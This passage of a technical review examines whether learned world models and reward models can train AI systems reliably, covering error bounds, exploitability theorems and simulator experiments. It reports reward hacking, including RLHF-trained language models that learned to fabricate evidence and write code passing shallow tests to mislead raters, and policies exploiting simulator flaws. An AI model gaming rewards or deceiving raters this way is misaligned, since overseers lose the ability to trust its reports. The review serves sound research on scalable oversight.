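# Whether learned world models can provide trustworthy training signals beyond human judgment

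## World models, reward models and the limits of human judgment

World models and reward models are both learned from data. A world model predicts what happens in an environment after a given action, and a reward model scores how good an outcome or an answer is. Developers use the two to train other AI systems without a person watching: the system acts, the world model predicts the consequences, and the reward model grades them. The usual alternative is to have people rate what the system does, which gets harder as systems become more capable than their raters. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the role of human raters in training has gradually shrunk. At first, people rated every answer. Then reward models learned from those ratings to score new answers, and now some rewards come directly from observed consequences, such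 as whether a program runs or a game is won. But a reward model's scores only approximate what people want, and training can exploit the difference. It is still an open question how far those scores can be trusted once the trained system is more capable than the people who built it.

The term "world model" is older than the technology. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Craik in 1943 and to the cognitive science of the 1960s, when theorists proposed internal models to explain mental simulation and planning. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that reinforcement-learning researchers often use the term to mean a learned rule for how situations change plus a predictor of reward, while others use it for almost any general-purpose simulator. It is clearer to call the predictor of events the "world model" and the scorer the "reward model",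 because they fail in different ways.

Hou and colleagues add that a model's predictions must change correctly with the action as well as look plausible, which matters a great deal for training. If a video model shows a drawer sliding open whether or not the gripper reached the handle, then even if the video looks realistic, a robot would learn nothing from it about opening drawers.

### Basic terms

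Suppose an operator tells a robot arm to open a drawer. The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including the positions of the arm and drawer and whether the drawer sticks. The robot usually sees only part of this, through a camera. An *action* is one command to the motors, such as moving the gripper two centimetres forward. The *policy* is the system being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each possible action, so the same scene can lead to different attempts. In a modern robot, the policy is a large neural network that takes in the camera image and the instruction; in a chatbot, it is the language model itself. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the state changes after an action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the difference between policy and dynamics with a thermostat,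 which controls when the heater runs but not how fast the room warms.

A *reward* is a number that grades what happened: say, 1 at the moment the drawer comes open and 0 at every other step. One attempt from start to finish is an *episode*, and its *return* adds up the rewards while counting later ones for less. With a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

so a drawer that opens at step t earns γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, opening it at step 20 is worth about 0.12 and at step 40 about 0.015, which leaves almost no credit for a slow, careful approach. With γ = 0.997, the value that Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used for an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, the same two attempts are worth 0.94 and 0.89. A rough guide to how many steps ahead the objective looks is the *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ).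 That comes to 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and about 333 for γ = 0.997. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts a policy by trial and error so as to raise its expected return, the average over many episodes.

### Training in imagination

Trial and error requires many trials, and each one in the physical world uses time or other resources. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues that AI systems have passed human performance mainly where trials are easy to run, as in games, mathematics and coding. A robot works in real time, a single machine-learning experiment can take days, and a scientific result can take months to validate. Even fast trials may be unwelcome, since few people would let a half-trained agent practise on their real bank account. Yang proposes training agents mostly inside a world model and using the real world sparingly, for fresh data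 and tests.

*Training in imagination* means improving a policy on episodes that a world model generates, without acting in the real environment during the update. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for a real robot arm in *World-Gymnast*, where one test instruction was to open a drawer.

1. **Collect real data.** Robots act, and researchers record what the cameras saw and what the arms did. World-Gymnast drew on large existing collections of such recordings.
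2. **Fit the world model.** A video-generating network, here with 600 million parameters, learns to predict the next camera images from the previous images and the arm's actions.
3. **Generate episodes.** The world model starts from a single image of a scene. The policy picks actions, the world model draws what the camera would see next, the policy responds to that drawing, and so on for up to 40 steps. No motor moves.
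4. **Score them.** A separate model that reads both images and text (GPT-4o in this experiment) looks at the imagined episode and returns pass or fail.
5. **Update the policy.** The policy makes eight attempts from the same starting image, and training compares each score with the group's average. If three of the eight pass, the average is 0.375. Each pass then gets a weight of about +1.2 and each failure about −0.7, and the update makes the actions in the passing attempts more likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, and the method throws the group away.
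6. **Test in reality.** The updated policy controls a physical arm, and the team counts successes.

On the physical arm, the success rate for opening the drawer rose from 40% before training in imagination to 58% after it. A policy trained in a hand-built software simulator that included digital copies of the test scenes reached 34%. The gain from imagined training is modest relative to the uncertainty (the standard errors are 10 and 4 points), and the success rate for closing the drawer stayed at 62%. The harder tasks provide stronger evidence for the method. The success rate for putting a toy eggplant into a sink, for example, rose from 4% to 72%, although none of the four test tasks had been part of the imagined training.

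After the test, Sharma and colleagues updated the world model with around 100 real recordings per task. With further training in the updated model, the success rate for closing the drawer reached 95%. Fresh data helps because a changing policy reaches situations the old recordings never covered, where the world model has to extrapolate and each wrong frame becomes input to the next prediction. Another current robot simulator has the same limitation. On the project page for *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, Wang, Chou and colleagues warn that "the cloth will look strange" if users of the demo push the arms beyond what the training data covers.

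An agent can also be trained without new real interaction until the final test. Hafner and colleagues fitted a world model to recorded Minecraft play, then trained a policy to imitate the recordings and a reward model to predict their rewards. They then improved the policy using only episodes generated by the world model. The agent could obtain diamonds in the real game, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

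### What will happen, and whether it is good

A training signal for the drawer robot requires predicting where an arm movement will leave the drawer and judging whether the drawer should end up there. World-Gymnast used a world model to predict the dynamics and a separate model for the reward. Even a perfect model of one would not have provided the other.

A faulty world model can mislead training even when the scorer is flawless. For example, a robot's gripper might close a centimetre short of a drawer handle. In reality the drawer would stay shut, but the world model was trained on thousands of recordings in which a closing gripper precedes an opening drawer, so it generates frames of the drawer opening. The scorer correctly classifies the drawer in those frames as open, and training reinforces a movement that misses the handle. This is called *hallucinated success*. *Model exploitation*,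 which can be defined mathematically, occurs when a policy does well in a world model because of the model's errors and does worse in reality. Sharma and colleagues name the exploitation of hallucinated physics as a risk of their own method and recommend rigorous safety checks before any critical use.

A reward model can misjudge what happened even when the physics is accurate. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a robot in a conventional physics simulator to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The simulator records the position of every drawer, so the true outcome was known. The attempts were scored by Robometer, a learned reward model that works from camera images. Given one successful and one failed attempt chosen at random, Robometer scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure consisted of opening the wrong drawer, that figure dropped to about 54%,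 where chance would give 50%. Most failed attempts achieve very little and are easy to mark down, but opening the upper drawer looks like progress. More accurate physics would not help here, because the error is in the reward model. When a policy raises its score through flaws like this one instead of doing the intended task, it is usually called *reward hacking*.

### Learning from human ratings

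*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, is the best-known way to get a reward model. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers and asking which is better, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Standard RLHF has no dynamics. Each episode consists only of a prompt and its answer, and nothing in the training predicts what will happen if someone acts on the answer. RLHF is now one of several training methods that developers use; for mathematics and code, they also train on rewards from automatic checks.

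Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on the fact that people can often recognise a good answer they could not have specified in advance. Their reliability at this has received less scrutiny than one might expect. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that most of the major RLHF papers give no figures for agreement between raters.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguished the true reward (whether an answer is correct), the human rating (whether a person thinks it is correct) and a learned score that imitates human ratings. They trained small language models on the learned score and had people check the output, allowing three minutes for a question about a long text and ten for a computer program. After training on a reward model built from general user preferences, people approved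 the reading answers 9.4 percentage points more often. Approval of programs rose 14.3 points in the equivalent test. Correctness barely changed in either. Raters also became worse at spotting errors, accepting wrong reading answers about 24 points more often and wrong programs about 18 points more often. Some models had learned to fabricate supporting evidence, and others to write code that passed the simple tests a hurried person would think of.

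Those models are long out of date, and raters with more time would presumably have caught more errors. But the mechanism does not depend on model size. Optimization reinforces whatever raises approval, and being right is only one way to do that. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which raters mark down correct answers because they cannot follow a more capable model. *Scalable oversight* is the general problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge unaided.

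### Three cases of "beyond human judgment"

The phrase "beyond human judgment" covers situations that call for quite different remedies. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranked tasks by how hard they are to supervise. The easiest are those that people can demonstrate, such as picking up a block, and these are not beyond human judgment. The harder tasks can usefully be divided into three cases.

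In the **first case**, people cannot perform the task but can recognise success. Irving and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip. Anyone can see whether the robot did a flip, even though hardly anyone could work out the motor commands. The drawer robot usually fits this case too. Human judgments are a sound basis for training in this case, and a learned reward model mainly saves labour by reproducing them at scale.

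In the **second case**, people cannot judge the action but can judge its result. Only a Go player about as strong as AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, can tell whether one of its moves is good. But if two copies of the program play the game to its end, even a novice can count the score. The rules of Go serve as an *exact checker*, a procedure that decides success by fixed rules. One finished game is evidence about the move, not proof, because the result also depends on every later move. In the drawer example, the drawer might jam, and the robot might brace itself against the cabinet and pull at an odd angle. An onlooker may not know whether this will free the drawer or break it, but can see which happened a few seconds later. A world model is most useful in this second case because it can predict the result before anyone acts. A person or a checker can then judge the predicted result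 instead of the action, though errors in the prediction make that judgment less reliable.

In the **third case**, people cannot judge the result either. The drawer is open, but the pull may have cracked a runner deep inside the cabinet, where nobody can look, and the cracked runner would give way next year. Irving and colleagues worry about a version of this case in which an answer contains a flaw too subtle for a person to detect. A world model might well predict the crack, but no inspection would confirm the prediction, and the model would have had little data on hidden cracks to learn from. This leaves open both what will happen and whether it is good.

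A task can move between cases as tools improve. A mathematical proof that no referee can follow is in the third case, but it moves to the second once someone writes it in a form that a proof checker can verify. Timing also matters, because a result that anyone could judge in twenty years can't be used for training now.

### What "trustworthy" means

Here, a training signal is trustworthy if improvement on the signal brings improvement on the real aim, even under strong optimization, when training searches extensively for whatever scores best.

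The working meaning above relaxes a condition from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. This condition is too strict for practical use because almost no proxy other than the true reward would meet it, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises it on those grounds. That paper instead counts optimizing a proxy as reward hacking only if the true reward ends up below a set threshold. The working meaning also tolerates imperfection. A reward model that is slightly wrong about how far a drawer must open can still be trustworthy, as long as optimizing it further keeps producing robots that open drawers.

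The definition includes the clause about strong optimization because early training results can mislead. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. They also cite a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead fooled the reward model by placing itself between the camera and the object. World-Gymnast's rise from 40% to 58% is therefore evidence for the first half of the definition, but only for one or two days of training on four processors. Testing the second half would require training well past that point while continuing to check results on the physical arm.

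A reward model that is accurate before training may not stay accurate during it. Robometer's 85% accuracy was measured on attempts by a policy that had not yet trained on its rewards, and training changes which attempts the robot makes.

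## What the mathematics says about training on an imperfect model

Every learned world model gets some predictions wrong. Researchers have worked out how much these errors can make a policy's return in the model differ from its real return, and when they can make the worse of two policies look better.

### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the result now known as the *simulation lemma*. If a model gets the probability of every transition and the size of every reward nearly right, then every policy has nearly the same return in the model as in reality. The required accuracy rises with the number of states and the number of steps over which the return is calculated.

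The lemma covers every policy, including the one that training produces, so strong optimization cannot break the guarantee. But the condition is hard to meet because it applies to all states and actions, including those that nobody has tried.

Kearns and Singh built an exploration algorithm around this condition. The algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and treats a state as known only after enough tries. Its working model sends every transition out of the known states to a dead end with no reward, so a policy can't score well by going where the model has too little data. But the number of tries in their proof grows with the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the states means 16 times as many tries in each one. That might be feasible for a small grid, but not for a robot with a camera, which can produce more different images than anyone could collect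 even once.

Later work made the lemma sharper. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. If a gripper never slips in reality and the model gives it a 1% chance of slipping, that error contributes a δ of 0.01. With rewards between 0 and 1 and no reward error, the standard form of the lemma limits the gap between real and modelled return to γδ/(1−γ)². Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved a better limit:

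gap ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ))

For δ = 0.01, the two limits work out as follows.

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible return | Standard limit on the gap | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 1,108 | 256 |

In the last row, the standard limit is over three times the largest possible return, so it carries no information. In the standard proof, the misplaced probability grows by 1 percentage point at every step and reaches 100% after 100 steps. Lobel and Parr instead tracked the share of probability that the model still places correctly. That share shrinks by at most 1% of itself per step, so at least 37% remains after 100 steps.

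Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches this limit, so no better limit is possible under the same assumptions. A robot version of their case is a gripper that earns one point for every step it holds a drawer open. In reality it never slips, but in the model it has a 1% chance per step of slipping for good. With γ = 0.99, the real return is 100 and the modelled return is about 50.

Optimizing a policy inside the model can double the error. The model might underestimate the best policy's return by the full gap and overestimate another's by the same amount. Training then picks the other policy, whose real return could be lower by twice the gap. For γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, that is a loss of up to 1.65 out of a possible 10.

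### Reward error and dynamics error

The δ measure has an awkward property: it ignores how wrong a prediction is. If the real drawer always ends up in one exact position, a model that always predicts a position one millimetre away has δ = 1, and so does a model that puts the drawer in another room. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, used distance instead, and gave the reward model its own term:

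|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_rew · 1/(1−γ) + ε_dyn · γL_r(1+L_π) / [(1−γ)(1−γL_f(1+L_π))]

Here J is a policy's real return and Ĵ is its return in the learned model. ε_rew is the largest error in any single reward, and ε_dyn is the largest distance between a predicted next state and the real one. The three L terms are *Lipschitz constants*, which cap how strongly an output can respond to a change in its input. For two states one unit apart, L_f caps the distance between their next states, L_r the difference in their rewards, and L_π the difference in the policy's actions.

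With γ = 0.9, L_r = L_f = 1 and L_π = 0, the bound multiplies reward error by 10 and dynamics error by 90. A reward error can recur at each step, and the discounted sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … is 10. A dynamics error also accumulates, so if each prediction is a millimetre off, the imagined gripper can be one millimetre from the real one after one step, two after two steps, and so on. The discounted sum of those drifts is 90 millimetres.

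Setting L_π to 0 is a strong assumption, because it means the policy takes the same action whatever it sees. With L_π = 0.1, the multiplier on dynamics error rises from 90 to 990. Once L_π reaches about 0.11, the formula no longer applies, since it requires γL_f(1+L_π) to stay below 1. Timor and colleagues leave that range as an open question, though a robot that steers by camera could easily fall into it. In practice, reacting to what it sees often helps a robot correct drift, but a worst-case bound also has to cover policies that steer the wrong way. The multiplier is smaller in environments where deviations die out by themselves. With L_f = 0.5 and a constant policy, it is about 16.

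Timor and colleagues checked the inequality in 525 test configurations, each with a known environment, a policy and a deliberately perturbed model. It held in all of them, but at the median the bound was about 65 times larger than the actual gap. The median factor was 29 on a standard family of control problems and 286 on synthetic ones. On both benchmarks, the actual gap in the closest case was within about 0.1% of the bound, so dividing every bound by 65 would greatly underestimate some gaps.

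They also measured how quickly each kind of error falls with more data. In an artificial environment built from small random neural networks, ten times as much data cut squared reward error by about 89% but squared dynamics error by only about 22%. On that evidence, dynamics error is more damaging and also takes more data to reduce. But the comparison favors reward models. The reward was a single number, while the dynamics model had to predict a whole state. The reward also came from a fixed function that the researchers could query exactly, and nobody has such a function for whether an answer is good advice.

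### Random noise and systematic bias

Some reward errors do little harm. Suppose pulling a drawer gently is worth 0.6, yanking it is worth 0.5, and each score carries a random error of around 0.3. A single comparison could easily favor yanking. Averaged over 100 attempts of each kind, the typical error falls to 0.03, and over 10,000 it falls to 0.003, so the gentle pull comes out ahead. A similar result holds for REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. Timor and colleagues proved that random reward noise with an average of zero leaves the expected direction of each update unchanged. The noise does add scatter to the updates, but the scatter shrinks as the number of attempts grows.

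Now suppose the scorer overrates every yank by 0.2. With more attempts, the average score for yanking converges to 0.7 instead of the true 0.5, and training shifts the policy towards yanking. The bias does harm because it varies with what the policy does. If the scorer overrated both movements by 0.2, the comparison between them would not change.

A learned reward model mostly produces errors of the harmful kind. Even if the people who labelled its training data made random mistakes, the fitted model typically gives the same wrong score each time it receives the same recording, whereas the noise theorem requires a fresh, independent error for every reward. A fixed world model has a similar limitation. Its imagined episodes may differ from one another, but generating a million of them only gives a very precise estimate of what happens in the model, without correcting the model's own error.

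### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Even if a model's fixed errors overrate as many policies as they underrate, choosing the policy with the highest estimate tends to select an overrated one.

Suppose two policies are each worth 10, and the model independently rates each one at 8 or 12 with equal probability. Each estimate is unbiased, but the higher of the two averages 11, because it is 12 in three cases out of four and 8 in the fourth. With ten such policies, the highest estimate is almost always 12, which overstates the selected policy's value by 2.

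*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analysed this effect in ordinary decisions, such as a firm choosing the project with the highest estimated profit. With three equally good options and normally distributed errors, the chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The shortfall is about 2 standard deviations for 30 options and nearly 5 for a million. It is smaller when some options really are better. If the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall for three options is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error.

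Overstatement does no harm if the options are equally good. It becomes harmful when the model rates some options more accurately than others. Suppose one policy is worth 11 and the model rates it correctly, while nine others are worth 10 and receive ratings of 8 or 12 as before. In 511 cases out of 512, at least one of the nine is rated 12 and gets chosen. The developer expects 12, gets 10, and has passed over a policy worth 11. Reinforcement learning compares far more than ten policies, so it tends to favour those whose value the model greatly overestimates.

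Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that moves each estimate towards a prior expectation, and moves noisier estimates further. If true values vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate's error has a standard deviation of 2, then an estimate of 12 shrinks to 10.4 and ranks below the reliable estimate of 11. The remedy depends on knowing how noisy each estimate is, which is hardest in unfamiliar situations.

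Even an accurate model needs this correction. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that optimization can exploit the errors of a model that is highly accurate on its training data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) reviewed papers that evaluated policies with estimated models and found that 25 of them (47%) defended their results by citing the model's accuracy. Another common defence was that the gains were stable across subsamples, but a bias shared by every subsample can also produce stable gains. Choosing the policy with one model and evaluating it with another trained on separate data doesn't reliably solve the problem either, because both models can make the same mistake. Real outcomes that weren't used to choose the policy are a much better test.

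### When a model reverses a ranking

People usually describe model exploitation in terms of inflated returns, as *RENEW* (2026) does. But a model could inflate every return and still lead training to the best policy. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, therefore based their definition on rankings. Call the real dynamics T and the learned dynamics T′. The pair is *exploitable*, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

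J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

A world model is exploitable if a policy π earns more than another policy π′ in reality but less in the model. For example, a model is exploitable if a gentle pull opens a drawer 80% of the time in reality and 70% of the time in the model, while a yank opens it 50% of the time in reality and 75% of the time in the model.

Their main theorem is that exploitation is unavoidable when the set of policies is rich enough. "Rich enough" means that the set contains an *open set*: some policy along with every sufficiently small adjustment to its action probabilities, in every state. The theorem has further conditions:

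- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- Both models are *non-trivial*, meaning that each gives different returns to at least some policies.
- The two models are *non-equivalent*, meaning that they do not rank all policies in exactly the same order.

The last condition is weaker than the conclusion, because two rankings can differ simply by one having a tie where the other has a winner. The theorem rules out a world model that only blurs distinctions and never ranks a worse policy strictly above a better one. Considering only policies close to the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic, does not avoid this result, since both of those sets contain open sets.

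The intuition comes from the gradient of a policy's return, which points in the direction of small changes that raise the return fastest. Suppose a policy has two adjustable settings. In reality, raising either setting by one unit adds 1 to the return, so the gradient is (1, 1). In the model it is (1, 0.8). If the first setting is raised by a small amount and the second is lowered by 1.1 times that amount, then per unit of change in the first setting, the modelled return rises by 1 − 0.88 = 0.12, while the real return falls by 1.1 − 1 = 0.1. The policies before and after this change are an exploiting pair. A change like this exists whenever the two gradients point in different directions. Exploiting pairs can be ruled out only if the gradients are aligned for every policy, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that the modelled and real returns then rank all policies identically.

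A model can be exploitable without any training run finding the exploit. In the same example, a learner that follows the model's gradient moves in the direction (1, 0.8), which also raises the real return. It would not move in the harmful direction, at least from that starting point.

The definition also does not determine the size of the reversal. In a three-state example where the largest possible return was 10, Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared several wrong models with the true one, using a simple family of policies. A model with δ = 0.81 produced a reversal of at most 0.66, while a model that was more accurate by that measure, with δ = 0.64, produced one of 4.35. A third, with δ = 0.14, produced none. So the largest one-step error is a poor predictor of how badly a model will mislead training, because a large error may not change the ranking of policies, while a smaller one may occur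 exactly where two policies differ.

### The same problem in reward models

The theorem extends an earlier result on rewards by Skalse and colleagues, who illustrate it with a cleaning robot. Cleaning each of three rooms, the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, is truly worth 1 point. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning the attic (1 true point) scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (2 true points), so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, no such reversal exists and the proxy can safely ignore the kitchen.

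That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy has the higher proxy score, 0.6 to 0.5, but the lower true value, 0.6 to 1.5. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the set of policies contains an open set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or scores them all the same.

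"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" concludes that learned reward models are almost certainly hackable and so cannot be optimized safely without further checks. It recommends using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. The paper acknowledges that its definition of hackability includes harmless cases. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy reward might give no credit for solving climate change, which technically makes it hackable, but the robot will not discover how to do that while learning to wash dishes.

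Errors in a reward model can cause every reversal in the ranking of policies that errors in a world model can, as well as some that world-model errors cannot. If a robot earns points just for pressing the left button, no mistake about what happens afterwards can change the ranking, but a reward model that rewards pressing the right button instead reverses it. For finite sets of policies, a useful unhackable reward proxy exists under mild conditions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no matching guarantee for world models, but in their counterexample all possible world models rank the policies identically, so there is no reversal to exploit.

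### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Since small reversals are inevitable on rich policy sets, a developer might settle for ruling out large ones. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call a model *ε-exploitable* if two policies exist whose ranking it reverses by more than ε on both sides: π is better than π′ by more than ε in reality, and worse by more than ε in the model. For rewards between 0 and 1, they use Lobel and Parr's limit to derive a *safe horizon*:

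H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

No reversal larger than ε can occur as long as the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most H, whatever policies training considers. If ε = 1, the most a policy can earn in one step, and δ = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20 and the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. With δ = 0.0001, the square root is 200 and the safe horizon is 101 steps, so making the model 100 times more accurate lengthens the safe horizon only about ninefold.

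This result is harsh partly because the tolerance stays fixed while the largest possible return grows with the horizon. One point is about 9% of the largest possible return at a horizon of 11, and about 1% at a horizon of 101. If the developer instead tolerates reversals of up to 10% of the largest possible return, the formula gives a safe horizon of about 12 steps for δ = 0.01 and about 1,112 for δ = 0.0001. With this tolerance, the safe horizon grows almost in proportion to accuracy.

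Either way, long horizons require a very small δ. The Minecraft agent described earlier had an effective horizon of about 333. A guarantee at that length would require δ to be below roughly one in 110,000 with the one-point tolerance, or one in 3,000 with the 10% tolerance. Because δ is the error for the worst-predicted action in the worst-predicted state, one poorly modelled part of the game would void the guarantee. For a model that generates video, slight differences in pixel noise that don't affect the task could still push δ close to 1. The safe horizon would then be barely two steps for ε = 1.

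The agent evidently worked anyway. The formula gives a horizon within which large reversals are impossible, and beyond it they may or may not occur. To prove that the limit cannot be improved in general, Bhamidipaty and colleagues constructed an environment with two actions, one that keeps the robot in a rewarding state and one that sometimes makes it leave that state for good. The learned model has the two actions swapped, a worst-case error that few real models make.

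### Average error and regret

Developers usually test a reward model on a sample of data and report its average error. A low average error does not imply low *regret*, the difference between the best achievable true return and the true return of the trained policy.

Suppose 999 of 1,000 recorded drawer attempts are ordinary, and the reward model scores them all correctly, with the best worth 0.8. The other attempt is a violent yank that breaks the drawer. It is worth 0, but the model scores it 1. The average error on the data is only 0.001, yet a policy trained on these scores learns to yank every time and earns nothing, so its regret is 0.8. The error barely affected the average because the earlier policy rarely yanked, and that is no longer true after training.

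A low enough average error does limit the error on every behaviour in the data, but how low it must be depends on the rarest behaviour. If a behaviour makes up a share p of the data, its error can be as large as the average error divided by p. The yank makes up 0.1% of the data, so guaranteeing that the model misjudges it by no more than 0.1 requires an average error of at most 0.0001. The required error becomes impractically low for longer tasks. Forty steps with two choices at each step allow about a trillion action sequences, most of which will never appear in any dataset.

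*Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking as occurring when optimizing a proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, but the correlation may fail on other behaviour. Penalizing drift from the base policy, as RLHF does, can therefore help.

### Even a perfect reward function can fail

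*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) showed that writing the reward function by hand, where the task allows it, may not be enough, because a flawed world model can generate states that never occur in reality. A reward function can be correct for every real state and still give a useless reward for one of these.

Talvitie's example is a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. Each shot deducts 1 point, an ordinary hit earns 10 and a bullseye earns 20. The world model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous image. If the patch is too small to include the bullet below a target, the model predicts a malformed explosion. The hand-written reward function checks for the correct explosion shape, so it awards nothing. A planner using this model would calculate that shooting loses a point and gains none. This is the opposite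 of hallucinated success, because the model's error makes the policy miss a real opportunity.

In this version of the game, planning failed with the "perfect" reward function, even when Talvitie trained the world model to recover from its own errors. Talvitie fixed this by running the same actions in the game and the model side by side, and training the reward model to assign the real reward to the corresponding imagined image. The reward model learned that a malformed explosion means a hit. Planning then worked about as well as it did with a perfect world model, although the explosions were still wrong.

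Talvitie also proved a bound that depends only on how well the imagined rewards match the real ones at each step. Errors in the imagined states do not affect the bound if the rewards are right. The proof assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that the actions in imagined episodes do not depend on what the policy sees. Under these assumptions, the result suggests that developers should test a reward model on the world model's own output, since a reward model that is accurate on real images may not be accurate on imagined ones. This test requires real rewards for the same actions, so it cannot be used where nobody can tell whether the real attempt succeeded.

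### Applying worst-case theorems to a trained model

The main obstacle to applying these formulas to a particular trained model is that nobody knows the numbers to put into them. Both δ and ε_dyn are maximums over all states and actions, and a test set can only sample some of them. Even to be 95% confident that one action in one state fails less than once in 10,000 tries, a tester would need about 30,000 tries without a failure. The exploitability theorem and the safe horizon also assume finitely many states that the policy can observe fully, but a robot with a camera sees only part of its surroundings.

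A neural network with far fewer parameters than there are states cannot adjust its behaviour in each state independently, so the set of policies it can represent may not contain an open set, in which case the exploitability theorem does not strictly apply. The gradient argument still applies wherever the gradients of the real and modelled returns with respect to the network's parameters point in different directions, and it would be surprising if they never did.

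The theorems show that accuracy alone does not, in general, make an imperfect model safe for unlimited optimization. Safety also requires some restriction, whether on the policies, the horizon or the size of error that the developer will accept. The theorems also indicate that dynamics errors do much more harm over longer horizons, and that systematic reward errors deserve more attention than random ones. They cannot predict whether a given training run will find an exploit, or how much performance would be lost if it did. Skalse and colleagues note of their own result that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

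Testing the trained policy directly avoids most of these difficulties. The theorems cover all policies at once, but a developer needs to know only about the one they intend to use. A hundred independent real trials measure its success rate with a standard error of at most five percentage points, however inaccurate the world model was. The result holds only for that policy under similar conditions, so the policy needs to be tested again after further training. Testing also requires someone who can tell whether each trial succeeded.

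## Experiments in which policies exploit a learned simulator

Theory cannot predict whether a given training run will find the flaws in its world model, but experiments show that some do. In an early example, Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and fitted a world model that predicts a compressed version of the next image and whether the player dies. They then trained a small controller entirely inside that model and tested it in the actual game.

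In the first attempts, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller's movements made it disappear. Neither trick works in the actual game. The model was trained only on random play, so it was unreliable in situations that random play rarely reaches. The controller also received the model's internal memory as an input, which made it easier for training to find movements that disrupted the simulation.

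Ha and Schmidhuber responded by making the model noisier. The model outputs a probability for each possible next image, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how widely it samples from them. At a higher temperature the fireballs move less predictably, so a trick that needs one precise response from the model works less often. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and averaged each controller's score over 100 episodes of the game.

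| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the game, and the best entry on a public leaderboard scored 820. The two controllers with near-perfect scores in the model did slightly worse than random play in the game itself. According to a longer version of the paper, the imagined monsters never fired at the lowest temperature, whatever the controller did, so the controller could not learn to dodge. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the controller did better in the game than in training.

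The scores in the model couldn't guide the choice of temperature, because they were highest at the settings that produced the worst controllers. Ha and Schmidhuber found the setting that worked by testing controllers in the real game hundreds of times, which is much harder to do for most tasks outside video games. Noise is also a limited defence against stronger policies. It disrupts tricks that depend on a precise response from the model, but if the model wrongly predicts on average that some movement is safe, a policy can exploit that error at any temperature.

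### A box that moved by itself

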